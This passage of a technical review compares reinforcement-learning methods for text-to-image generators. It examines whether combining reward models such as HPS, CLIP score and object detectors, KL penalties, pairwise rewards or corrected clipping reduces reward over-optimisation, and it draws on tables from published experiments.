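| MixGRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.349 | 0.415 | 0.229 | 1.416 | 3.430 |

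The DanceGRPO rows, which come from another laboratory, confirm the earlier result. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone lowered the CLIP score and UnifiedReward, and adding the CLIP score as a second reward reversed both declines. ImageReward also rose much more with two rewards than with one. PickScore again barely changed, so it would have been little help in choosing between the models.

Adding the second reward made less difference with MixGRPO than with DanceGRPO. ImageReward rose by 0.020 and UnifiedReward by 0.060, compared with 0.173 and 0.107 for DanceGRPO. This is because training on HPS-v2.1 alone did less harm with MixGRPO, leaving UnifiedReward unchanged.

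That single-reward run reached a higher HPS-v2.1 score than DanceGRPO did with the same reward, yet scored better on every other measure. Its ImageReward score was even higher than that of DanceGRPO with two rewards, and its UnifiedReward score was almost the same. A model can therefore reach a given HPS-v2.1 score with more or less damage, depending on how it is trained, and changing the algorithm may help as much as adding a reward.

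Part of MixGRPO's advantage may come from how it generates test images. Li and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and instead used "hybrid inference" at test time, a change to the sampling that they say can greatly reduce reward hacking. If they also used it for the HPS-only run, the table understates how much damage training on HPS alone does without it.

The reward for matching the prompt could also explain the held-out gains. Li and colleagues describe ImageReward as emphasising fidelity and agreement between image and text, and UnifiedReward as concentrating on meaning. Training with that reward should raise both scores, whether or not the generator still exploits HPS-v2.1.

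Another of their runs suggests that the overlap is considerable. This run used HPS-v2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward with equal weights, again summing advantages, and MixGRPO reached 3.418 on UnifiedReward. It had reached 3.430 when UnifiedReward was held out and the CLIP score was included in training. The difference is too small to rank the two runs, but training on UnifiedReward directly should have given a clear lead if the CLIP score were largely unrelated to it.

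The four-reward run scored well on all four measures, including 0.367 on HPS-v2.1, 0.237 on PickScore and 1.629 on ImageReward. But all four were now training rewards, so these scores can no longer show whether the run over-optimised them. Developers who add a reward model to training have one fewer left for this check.

### HPS with an object detector

Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, paired HPS with a very different reward, the object detector Grounding DINO. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model, so the results are better evidence about the rewards than about any particular way of training a denoiser.

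Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores over runs of about 3,000 steps each. Training on HPS alone improved the aesthetic scores but lowered those for composition and agreement with the prompt. Training on the detector alone did roughly the reverse, steadily raising the detector's score while human-preference scores, aesthetics and DeQA fell. They plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS-only run because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards.

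When training used both rewards, the scores rose more steadily but only moderately. Hong and colleagues call this partial mitigation. The pictures were still over-saturated and unrealistic, which they attribute to training that still favoured gains in HPS.

They then tested the models on WISE, a separate benchmark for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table also includes ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and T2I-R1, an earlier method that combines four rewards.

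| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4750 | 0.5060 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 |
| T2I-R1, four rewards | 0.3370 | 0.4945 | 0.5675 |

The model trained on both rewards scored higher on realism and consistency than the models trained on either one alone, whereas a compromise between those two models would have scored between them. Realism also differs more from what HPS and the detector measure than GenEval does from the CLIP score. Among the experiments that compare one reward with two, this is the best evidence that joint training can do more than raise the score on the added reward.

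The effect is small, though. Adding the detector to HPS raised realism by 0.029, but ORM alone came within 0.006 of the pair and did slightly better on consistency. Replacing HPS with ORM would therefore have improved realism nearly as much as adding the detector, although the pictures would have been less attractive. T2I-R1 did a little better still, but it also has the model plan the picture before drawing it, so its lead can't be credited to the number of rewards.

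Realism also improved over the untrained model in every run, including the HPS-only run with its garish colours. On this benchmark, then, training on a single reward led to a smaller improvement, not a decline. Either WISE is insensitive to the faults that Hong and colleagues saw in the pictures, or the model gained enough elsewhere to outweigh them. The HPS-only model's good result also suggests that Hong and colleagues tested a version from before the collapse. If so, the comparison leaves out the main benefit they saw in the training curves, that the joint run stayed stable for longer.

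### Slower progress on each reward

A run with several rewards may look less over-optimised only because it has made less progress on each of them. Liang and colleagues report the numbers needed to judge how large this effect can be. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with PPO for 300 iterations per run. A copy of the generator took a partly denoised image and predicted the reward the finished image would get. In joint training, this copy had a separate output for each reward.

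| Generator | Reward | Before | Trained on this reward alone | Trained on all three | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP score | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.290 | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.173 | 0.391 | 0.344 | 78% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | 0.156 | 0.639 | 0.499 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP score | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 | 66% |
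| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPS-v2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 | 93% |

The scores before training are unusually low, partly because Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt.

All six gains shrank in the joint runs. Liang and colleagues attribute this to partial conflict between the rewards, but the way they mixed the training data could produce the same pattern. Each prompt comes with one of three types of reward, in equal numbers, so each reward guided only about a third as many images as it would have in its own run. Keeping 55% to 93% of the gain with a third of the data would not be surprising even if the rewards never conflicted.

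This arrangement also differs from DanceGRPO's, in which every image receives every reward. Here, apparently, no single image is scored on both GenEval and HPS-v2.1. Any restraint on over-optimisation therefore has to come through the generator's shared weights, when what it learns on the HPS prompts carries over to the GenEval prompts.

Adding a second reward model seems to reduce over-optimisation somewhat. With HPS added to GenEval, the generator kept the required objects and also drew fuller scenes with more natural composition. But Liang and colleagues found that the second reward only delayed reward hacking and made it less severe. The generator could still come to rely on shortcuts if trained long enough, so they recommend stopping early even when training with both rewards.

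Slower progress alone would also produce a delay. Liang and colleagues make this argument about the KL penalty. They report that runs with and without the penalty show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards, and conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long training takes. They don't compare runs at matched rewards for joint training, so the same objection could apply to it.

Liang and colleagues observed that hacking of fact-checking rewards such as GenEval can begin very early in training, presumably at a fairly low score. The three-reward run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 0.924 on GenEval, so if its pictures still had proper backgrounds at that point, slow progress cannot fully explain the lack of hacking. However, the only evidence for those backgrounds is sample pictures, and Liang and colleagues report no held-out score for any of their models.

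Held-out scores matter here because they contradict the claim about the KL penalty in at least one case. In the Flow-GRPO experiments of Liu and colleagues, the models trained with and without the penalty had the same GenEval accuracy but very different DeQA scores. A similar comparison between joint and single-reward training would answer much of the question of whether joint training reduces over-optimisation.

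### Comparing each run at its best

Ba and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because they report the best checkpoint of every run, so the single-reward models already benefit from early stopping. The next table gives averages on the Parti-Prompts benchmark. The joint runs used weighted sums of the rewards, with the weights listed in the order ICT, HP, CLIP score and HPS. No run used the aesthetic score, PickScore or ImageReward as a training reward.

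| Training reward | HPS | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | JDR on four rewards | JCR on four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2856 | 6.277 | 22.744 | 1.150 | | |
| HPS | 0.2994 | 6.344 | 22.690 | 1.179 | 8.03% | 3.06% |
| HP | 0.2809 | 6.288 | 22.769 | 1.169 | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| All four, 1:1:1:1 | 0.2958 | 6.284 | 22.690 | 1.146 | 12.68% | 3.19% |
| All four, 2:3:2:3 | 0.2971 | 6.285 | 22.684 | 1.164 | 13.42% | 2.57% |
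| All four, 4:4:1:1 | 0.2950 | 6.304 | 22.705 | 1.157 | 12.44% | 3.74% |

The run with weights of 2:3:2:3 kept 83% of the HPS-only run's gain in HPS, so it is nearly a matched control for that run. Its JDR was 13.42%, compared with 8.03% for HPS alone. The improvement came from the rewards left out of the HPS-only run. In that run, only 37% of images scored higher than the original model's on CLIP, and 42% on HP. With all four rewards, the shares were 47% and 56%.

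The held-out scores don't show the same improvement. The HPS-only model scored higher than all three joint models on both the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Its PickScore was within 0.02 of theirs, and all four models scored slightly below the untrained generator. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report their uncertainty. The aesthetic predictor and HPS are also both based on CLIP, which could favour the HPS-only model. Even so, these results show no sign that adding three rewards made the generator more robust.

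Whether the extra rewards helped also depends on which reward they were added to. The joint runs had a much higher JDR than training on HPS alone, but no higher than training on HP alone. This is despite the joint runs having trained on all four rewards that JDR counts, and the HP run on only one. Since HP is the better predictor of human choices, adding HPS and the CLIP score may have diluted a good signal.

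Joint training may delay deterioration, but reporting the best checkpoint hides this benefit. The paper's training curves follow JDR over time, and Ba and colleagues describe the single-reward runs as collapsing rapidly. The joint runs also deteriorated severely in the end. If they did so later, as in the experiments by Hong and by Liang, joint training would give the developer more time to stop before the damage. This would matter because a developer without a reliable held-out measure may not recognise the best checkpoint.

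Human raters didn't compare the joint and single-reward models directly, but they compared each with PG-OT. PG-OT won 80% of comparisons against the joint model (the 2:3:2:3 run), 76% against the untrained generator and 74% against the model trained on HPS alone. If joint training had made the pictures better, PG-OT should have won less often against the joint model than against the untrained generator, but it didn't. Each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so the joint model can't be distinguished from either of the other two. The model trained on HP alone did clearly better than the joint model, with PG-OT winning 61% of comparisons against it.

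## Why do jointly trained models still over-optimise, and what else helps?

Training on several reward models protects a generator only against errors that the models don't share. If two preference models both overrate glossy pictures, their sum overrates them too. GRPO's normalisation can add to the problem because it turns tiny score differences between similar images into full-sized advantages. Some remedies therefore keep the same set of rewards and instead limit how much the generator can change, or correct the reward model during training.

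### Errors that don't average out

A simple model illustrates how much a second reward model can help. Suppose that reward model $k$ gives an image the score $r^k = q + e^k$, where $q$ is the image's true quality and $e^k$ is an error with a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2$. The errors are unrelated to quality, but those of any two reward models have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the average of $K$ scores then has the variance

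$$\frac{s^2\,\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)}{K}.$$

The table gives this variance as a fraction of $s^2$.

| Reward models | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Very many | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the reward models' errors are independent, averaging two models instead of using one halves the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model removes only a tenth of the variance, and adding more models can't remove more than a fifth in total.

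Suppose that image quality and each reward model's error are normally distributed with the same variance. If a developer selects images by one model's score, half of the gain in the score is a gain in quality. If the developer averages two models' scores instead, that share rises to 67% when their errors are independent, but only to 53% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real reward models.

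Averaging the reward models' scores helps less during training than the variance suggests. The variance describes errors on a typical image, but training searches for images with the highest total scores, including those that several models overrate at once. Real training often makes the pictures worse, whereas in the simple model quality would still rise a little with every gain in the score. This is probably because the generator moves towards images unlike any in the reward models' training data, where the errors can be larger and more correlated. The correlation measured on the original generator's images may therefore be lower than the correlation during training.

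The correlation between two reward models' scores is a poor estimate of $\rho$, the correlation between their errors, because good models agree partly because both scores reflect the image's true quality. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error have equal variance, the scores have a correlation of 0.5 even though $\rho$ is 0. Separating shared errors from shared accuracy requires human judgements of the same images.

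### Faults that most reward models miss

Hong and colleagues used human judgement to test for structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head. When they trained Janus-Pro, its pictures often contained these artefacts with every reward they tried, including HPS and the object detector together.

The test used 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one clean and one containing an artefact. A reward model earned 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the flawed image higher. Guessing would average 0.50 points per pair, with a standard error of about 0.035.

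| Reward model | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

HPS and DeQA did about as well as guessing, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. The detector usually gave both images the same score, which is unsurprising because a warped racket can still be recognisable. UnifiedReward also often gave ties, but when it scored the two images differently, it was right 78% of the time, close to ArtifactReward's 80%.

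The test doesn't reveal $\rho$, because the results don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs. But HPS and DeQA scores contain almost no information about these artefacts, so adding their scores together would hardly help even if their errors were independent. DeQA's result also shows the limits of held-out measures, since DeQA detected the damage in the Flow-GRPO experiments of Liu and colleagues but would miss most of these artefacts.

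ArtifactReward is the model that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains artefacts, and takes the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the score. They left the model's weights unchanged and instead optimised the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images:

1. Ask a short initial question about each image and collect the wrong answers.
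2. Have a language model analyse some of these errors and suggest new wordings.
3. Keep the wordings that give the correct labels the highest probability, and repeat.

One resulting question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. If the optimisation used any of the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high an estimate for new images.

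Adding ArtifactReward to the training rewards raised realism considerably. The table shows WISE benchmark scores, judged by GPT-4o, for two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic quality, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic quality, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| HPS and detector | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
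| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |
| All three | 0.5765 | 0.5210 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 |

When the smaller model was trained on HPS and the detector, adding ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.4805 to 0.5765 but lowered aesthetic quality from 0.5960 to 0.5210. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop in aesthetic quality to less exaggerated colour. Once ArtifactReward was included, the detector added almost nothing to realism, so the choice of rewards mattered more than the number.

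The larger model also gives clearer evidence for joint training than the smaller one. Training with HPS alone lowered its realism below that of the untrained model, and adding the detector raised it above that level.

The improvement looks much smaller on a second benchmark, LLM4LLM, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges. For the 1B model trained on HPS and the detector, ArtifactReward raised the perception score (clarity, authenticity and aesthetics) only from 0.4482 to 0.4494. ArtifactReward is also a learned reward, so with longer training the generator could learn to exploit its errors.

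### How normalisation magnifies small differences

GRPO scales the advantages in every group to a standard deviation of 1, however similar the images are. If a reward model gives all the images nearly the same score, dividing by the tiny standard deviation $\sigma_r$ turns differences that may mean nothing into large advantages. *Pref-GRPO* calls this an "illusory advantage" and identifies it as a cause of over-optimisation.

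The simple error model makes the argument more precise. Write $\sigma_q$ for the standard deviation of true quality within a group. The correlation between an image's advantage and its true quality is then about

$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+s^2}}.$$

If $\sigma_q$ is twice the typical error $s$, the correlation is 0.89. If training makes the images so similar that $\sigma_q$ is half of $s$, the correlation falls to 0.45. The advantages are as large as before, but most of their variation now comes from errors.

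A small $\sigma_r$ alone doesn't indicate a problem, because changing a reward's units doesn't change its advantages. *Pref-GRPO* reports that training FLUX on HPS ruined the images at around step 160, earlier than training on UnifiedReward did, and links this to the smaller variance of HPS scores. But the two reward models use different units, so the smaller variance would support that explanation only if it were also smaller relative to each model's errors.

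Random errors tend to cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for saturated colour, pushes the generator the same way every time. Amplification is therefore most dangerous when it acts on a bias, including one that several reward models share.

The method proposed in *Pref-GRPO* compares images in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, picks the better image of every pair in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

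$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb 1\,(x^i \text{ beats } x^j).$$

GRPO then normalises the win rates in the usual way. With the default group of eight, each prompt needs 28 pairwise comparisons, which raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

The paper argues that win rates help because they are more spread out than raw scores, but this can't be the full explanation because the normalisation removes any difference in spread. If eight images are ranked without ties, the best one always gets an advantage of 1.53, even if all eight are almost identical. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier, which could get an advantage of up to 2.65 from raw scores. Comparing two images directly may also be more reliable than scoring each one alone.

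The results for FLUX suggest that this last point matters most. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge how many of a prompt's requirements an image meets. ImageReward and the aesthetic score were not used in training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS and CLIP score, summed | 61.81 | 64.85 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
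| UnifiedReward, raw scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |
| Pairwise model and CLIP score | 70.02 | 71.26 | 1.41 | 6.44 |

Turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while switching to the pairwise model added another 5.1. The win rates did make the pictures less unnaturally dark, which was the typical fault with UnifiedReward. *Pref-GRPO* therefore treats this change of objective as the main source of stability, though the evidence for that is mostly visual.

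In another test, the researchers reversed 10% of the pairwise decisions at random. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92 but stayed well above every run trained on raw scores. This fits the view that random noise does less harm than a consistent bias.

Two rows of the table combine rewards. Adding the CLIP score to HPS restored prompt-following but only partly reduced the over-saturation. Adding it to the pairwise model improved prompt-following and slightly lowered the image-quality scores, without obvious reward hacking. The pairwise model was already stable without the CLIP score, so this result shows that the two can work together but not that joint training prevented the hacking.

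### Does normalising each reward separately make this worse?

Summing advantages can give more influence to errors in a preference score with a narrow range, because it weights each reward by $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$. In the earlier group of four images with text scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, if the standard deviations stay fixed, an error of 0.01 in one image's preference score changes its advantage by 0.03 under summing rewards and by 0.45 under summing advantages.

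Separate normalisation magnifies true differences in preference by the same factor as noise. It therefore makes noise a bigger problem only when it shifts weight towards a reward whose differences within the group are less reliable. This could happen late in training, when a preference model gives the images similar scores but their text accuracy still differs.

If every image in the group has the correct text, only the preference score varies, and both rules magnify its errors equally. *Pref-GRPO* doesn't test whether separate normalisation increases over-optimisation, because its run with two rewards added the raw scores together.

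A simpler remedy is to leave out the division. *GARDO* tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with text accuracy as the only reward. Accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, and the score on HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, rose from 8.11 to 8.32. The original generator scored 9.70, so most of the drop in HPSv3 score remained. The effect might be larger with a preference model as the reward, since a preference model's scores are often closer together.

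With several rewards, not dividing by a standard deviation brings back the problem of different units. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would avoid that without magnifying reward differences within groups of nearly identical images.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty can limit the damage from errors that all the reward models share, because it doesn't depend on them. In its textbook form, the best distribution of images under a reward $R$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$ is

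$$p^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big).$$

If the original generator makes one image a thousand times less often than another, the rarer one needs a reward about $6.9\beta$ higher to become equally likely. This holds back bizarre images with high scores, but also good images that the original generator rarely makes.

*GARDO* measured the trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with GenEval as the only reward and 2,000 training steps per run. It used PickScore and HPSv3 as held-out measures and defined diversity as the average difference between images generated from the same prompt.

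| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| The same, with a penalty of weight 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
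| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalty prevented the loss of quality and diversity, but the model improved more slowly on GenEval. This comparison alone can't rule out Liang and colleagues' argument that the penalty only delays reward hacking.

A test with another algorithm, DiffusionNFT, is more informative. After 400 steps without a penalty, GenEval had reached 0.94 and HPSv3 had fallen to 5.66. With a penalty, GenEval took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, but HPSv3 was still 10.04. Because the two models have similar GenEval scores, slower progress can hardly explain the gap in HPSv3. Even with the penalty, the aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.55 and diversity from 21.84 to 13.70.

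These results agree with Flow-GRPO, which relies on the penalty, but not with DanceGRPO, which found little difference without it. The choice of reward may explain part of the disagreement. GenEval doesn't score a picture's overall look, so training on it depends more on the penalty to preserve that look than training on HPS-v2.1 does. The two implementations also differ in other ways, so this is only a possibility.

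All the runs in the table used a single training reward. In joint training, the developer would have to choose $\beta$ again to match the larger advantages.

### Applying the penalty only where scores look suspicious

GARDO tries to keep the benefit of the penalty without slowing training. It ranks each image within the batch by the training reward and by two other models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. It measures uncertainty as the image's win rate under the training reward minus its average win rate under the other two. For example, if the training reward is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 20% on average under the other two models has an uncertainty of 0.75.

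At first, the penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. The method raises or lowers this share as average uncertainty changes. It also replaces the reference model with the current generator after at most 100 updates, or sooner if the two have moved too far apart. Finally, to favour good images that differ from the rest of their group, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image-recognition network DINOv3.

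As the table shows, GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and kept HPSv3 much higher, at 9.27 instead of 6.73. Its HPSv3 score was still lower than those of the original generator and the run with an ordinary penalty. The diversity term accounts for about a quarter of the gain, since HPSv3 was 8.61 without it.

The selection works only when the other reward models disagree with the training reward. In Hong and colleagues' artefact test, the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 118 of 202 pairs, so it could leave many such images unpenalised. Replacing the reference model also removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can drift. In the text-accuracy runs, the HPSv3 score fell slightly from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400, while accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

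GARDO uses three reward models but trains the generator on only one. *GARDO* compares this with ordinary GRPO trained on a weighted sum of all three, with weights of 0.8 for text accuracy and 0.1 for each of the others. The joint run learned text accuracy much more slowly. The paper compares the two methods only on text accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which produced better pictures. The paper also doesn't combine GARDO with several training rewards.

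### Repairing the clipping

GRPO's clipping is supposed to stop an update from making a good image too much more probable at once. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that it often fails to do this in flow models. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the old and new predicted means at a denoising step, $\sigma_t$ the noise setting, $\Delta t$ the length of the step and $z$ the random noise that the sampler added. The logarithm of the probability ratio is

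$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}.$$

The first term is never positive and the second averages zero, so the ratio is typically below 1. For images with a positive advantage, clipping acts only when the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. In a Flow-GRPO run, Wang and colleagues found no ratios above that limit at any denoising step, but many below $1-\varepsilon$ at the last step. Clipping therefore restrained some updates away from bad images but none towards images with high rewards.

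GRPO-Guard removes the first term and the factors that depend on the noise level:

$$\log\hat\rho_t=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\log\rho_t+\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\right)=-\Delta\mu\cdot z.$$

The corrected logarithm is centred on zero, so both limits can take effect. GRPO-Guard also reweights the denoising steps, because the strongest gradients were about 20 times as large as the weakest, and this reduced the difference to about 2.5 times.

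The comparison is useful because the standard and corrected runs reached almost the same training reward. Held-out quality in the table is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.

| Generator and training reward | Training reward, standard | Training reward, GRPO-Guard | Held-out quality, standard | Held-out quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
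| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The standard method was Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX, and no run used a KL penalty. GRPO-Guard raised held-out quality in every case, but on Stable Diffusion it didn't fully undo the damage from GenEval. The runs also differed in learning rates and clipping limits, which may have contributed.

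The quality measure can miss visible faults. The PickScore run with the standard method scored 1.16 on it, well above the original generator, yet Wang and colleagues observed nearly identical faces and distorted bodies in the run's pictures. They reported that GRPO-Guard reduced these faults. Human raters also favoured GRPO-Guard on image quality in a separate comparison of 100 pairs for each of the GenEval and text tasks.

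Each run used one reward, but the correction could also work with a sum of rewards or advantages because it changes only the probability ratio and the weighting of the steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fix a reward model that is wrong.

### A reward model that learns during training

A fixed reward model keeps rewarding the same mistake. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead update the reward model during training, using a method called Adv-GRPO. They start with PickScore and a set of reference images made by a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. When the new images score higher on average than the references, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and train the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher and the new images lower.

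This can correct an error even when every available preference model shares it, as long as the reference images don't have the same fault. If PickScore overrates glossy pictures and the references look natural, gloss lowers a picture's score. However, the generator also learns to imitate Qwen-Image, including any faults Qwen-Image has.

On Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82 and well above the original model's 21.70. Twelve expert raters preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70.0% of comparisons. Some of the bias remained, since Mao and colleagues found that training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality compared with the original generator.

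They therefore also tried DINO, an image-recognition network not trained on human preferences. They left its main network unchanged and trained a small classifier on top to separate reference images from generated ones. The raters preferred the resulting generator to the original on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69 in runs on the prompts for those tasks, even though neither measure was the reward.

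Rewards such as text accuracy follow fixed rules, so Mao and colleagues don't update them. They use a weighted sum of two rewards instead:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{rule}}+(1-\lambda)\,\operatorname{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x,x_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second reward measures how similar the generated image is to a reference image, not to its prompt. This method and Flow-GRPO both reached a text accuracy of 0.91, but the raters preferred the aesthetics of this method in 85.3% of comparisons. Because text accuracy was equal, slower progress on that reward can't explain the preference. This is good evidence that a second reward can reduce the damage from the first, but the reference images came from a stronger generator, and an ordinary set of reward models doesn't supply such images.

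Mao and colleagues also compared Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore and text accuracy together. The joint model scored 21.60 on PickScore and 0.91 on text accuracy. Adv-GRPO scored 22.78 and 0.91, but those figures come from two separate models, each trained for one task. The joint model's PickScore was slightly below the original generator's, so it seems to have learned almost nothing from that reward, which makes it a weak baseline for judging what joint training can do.
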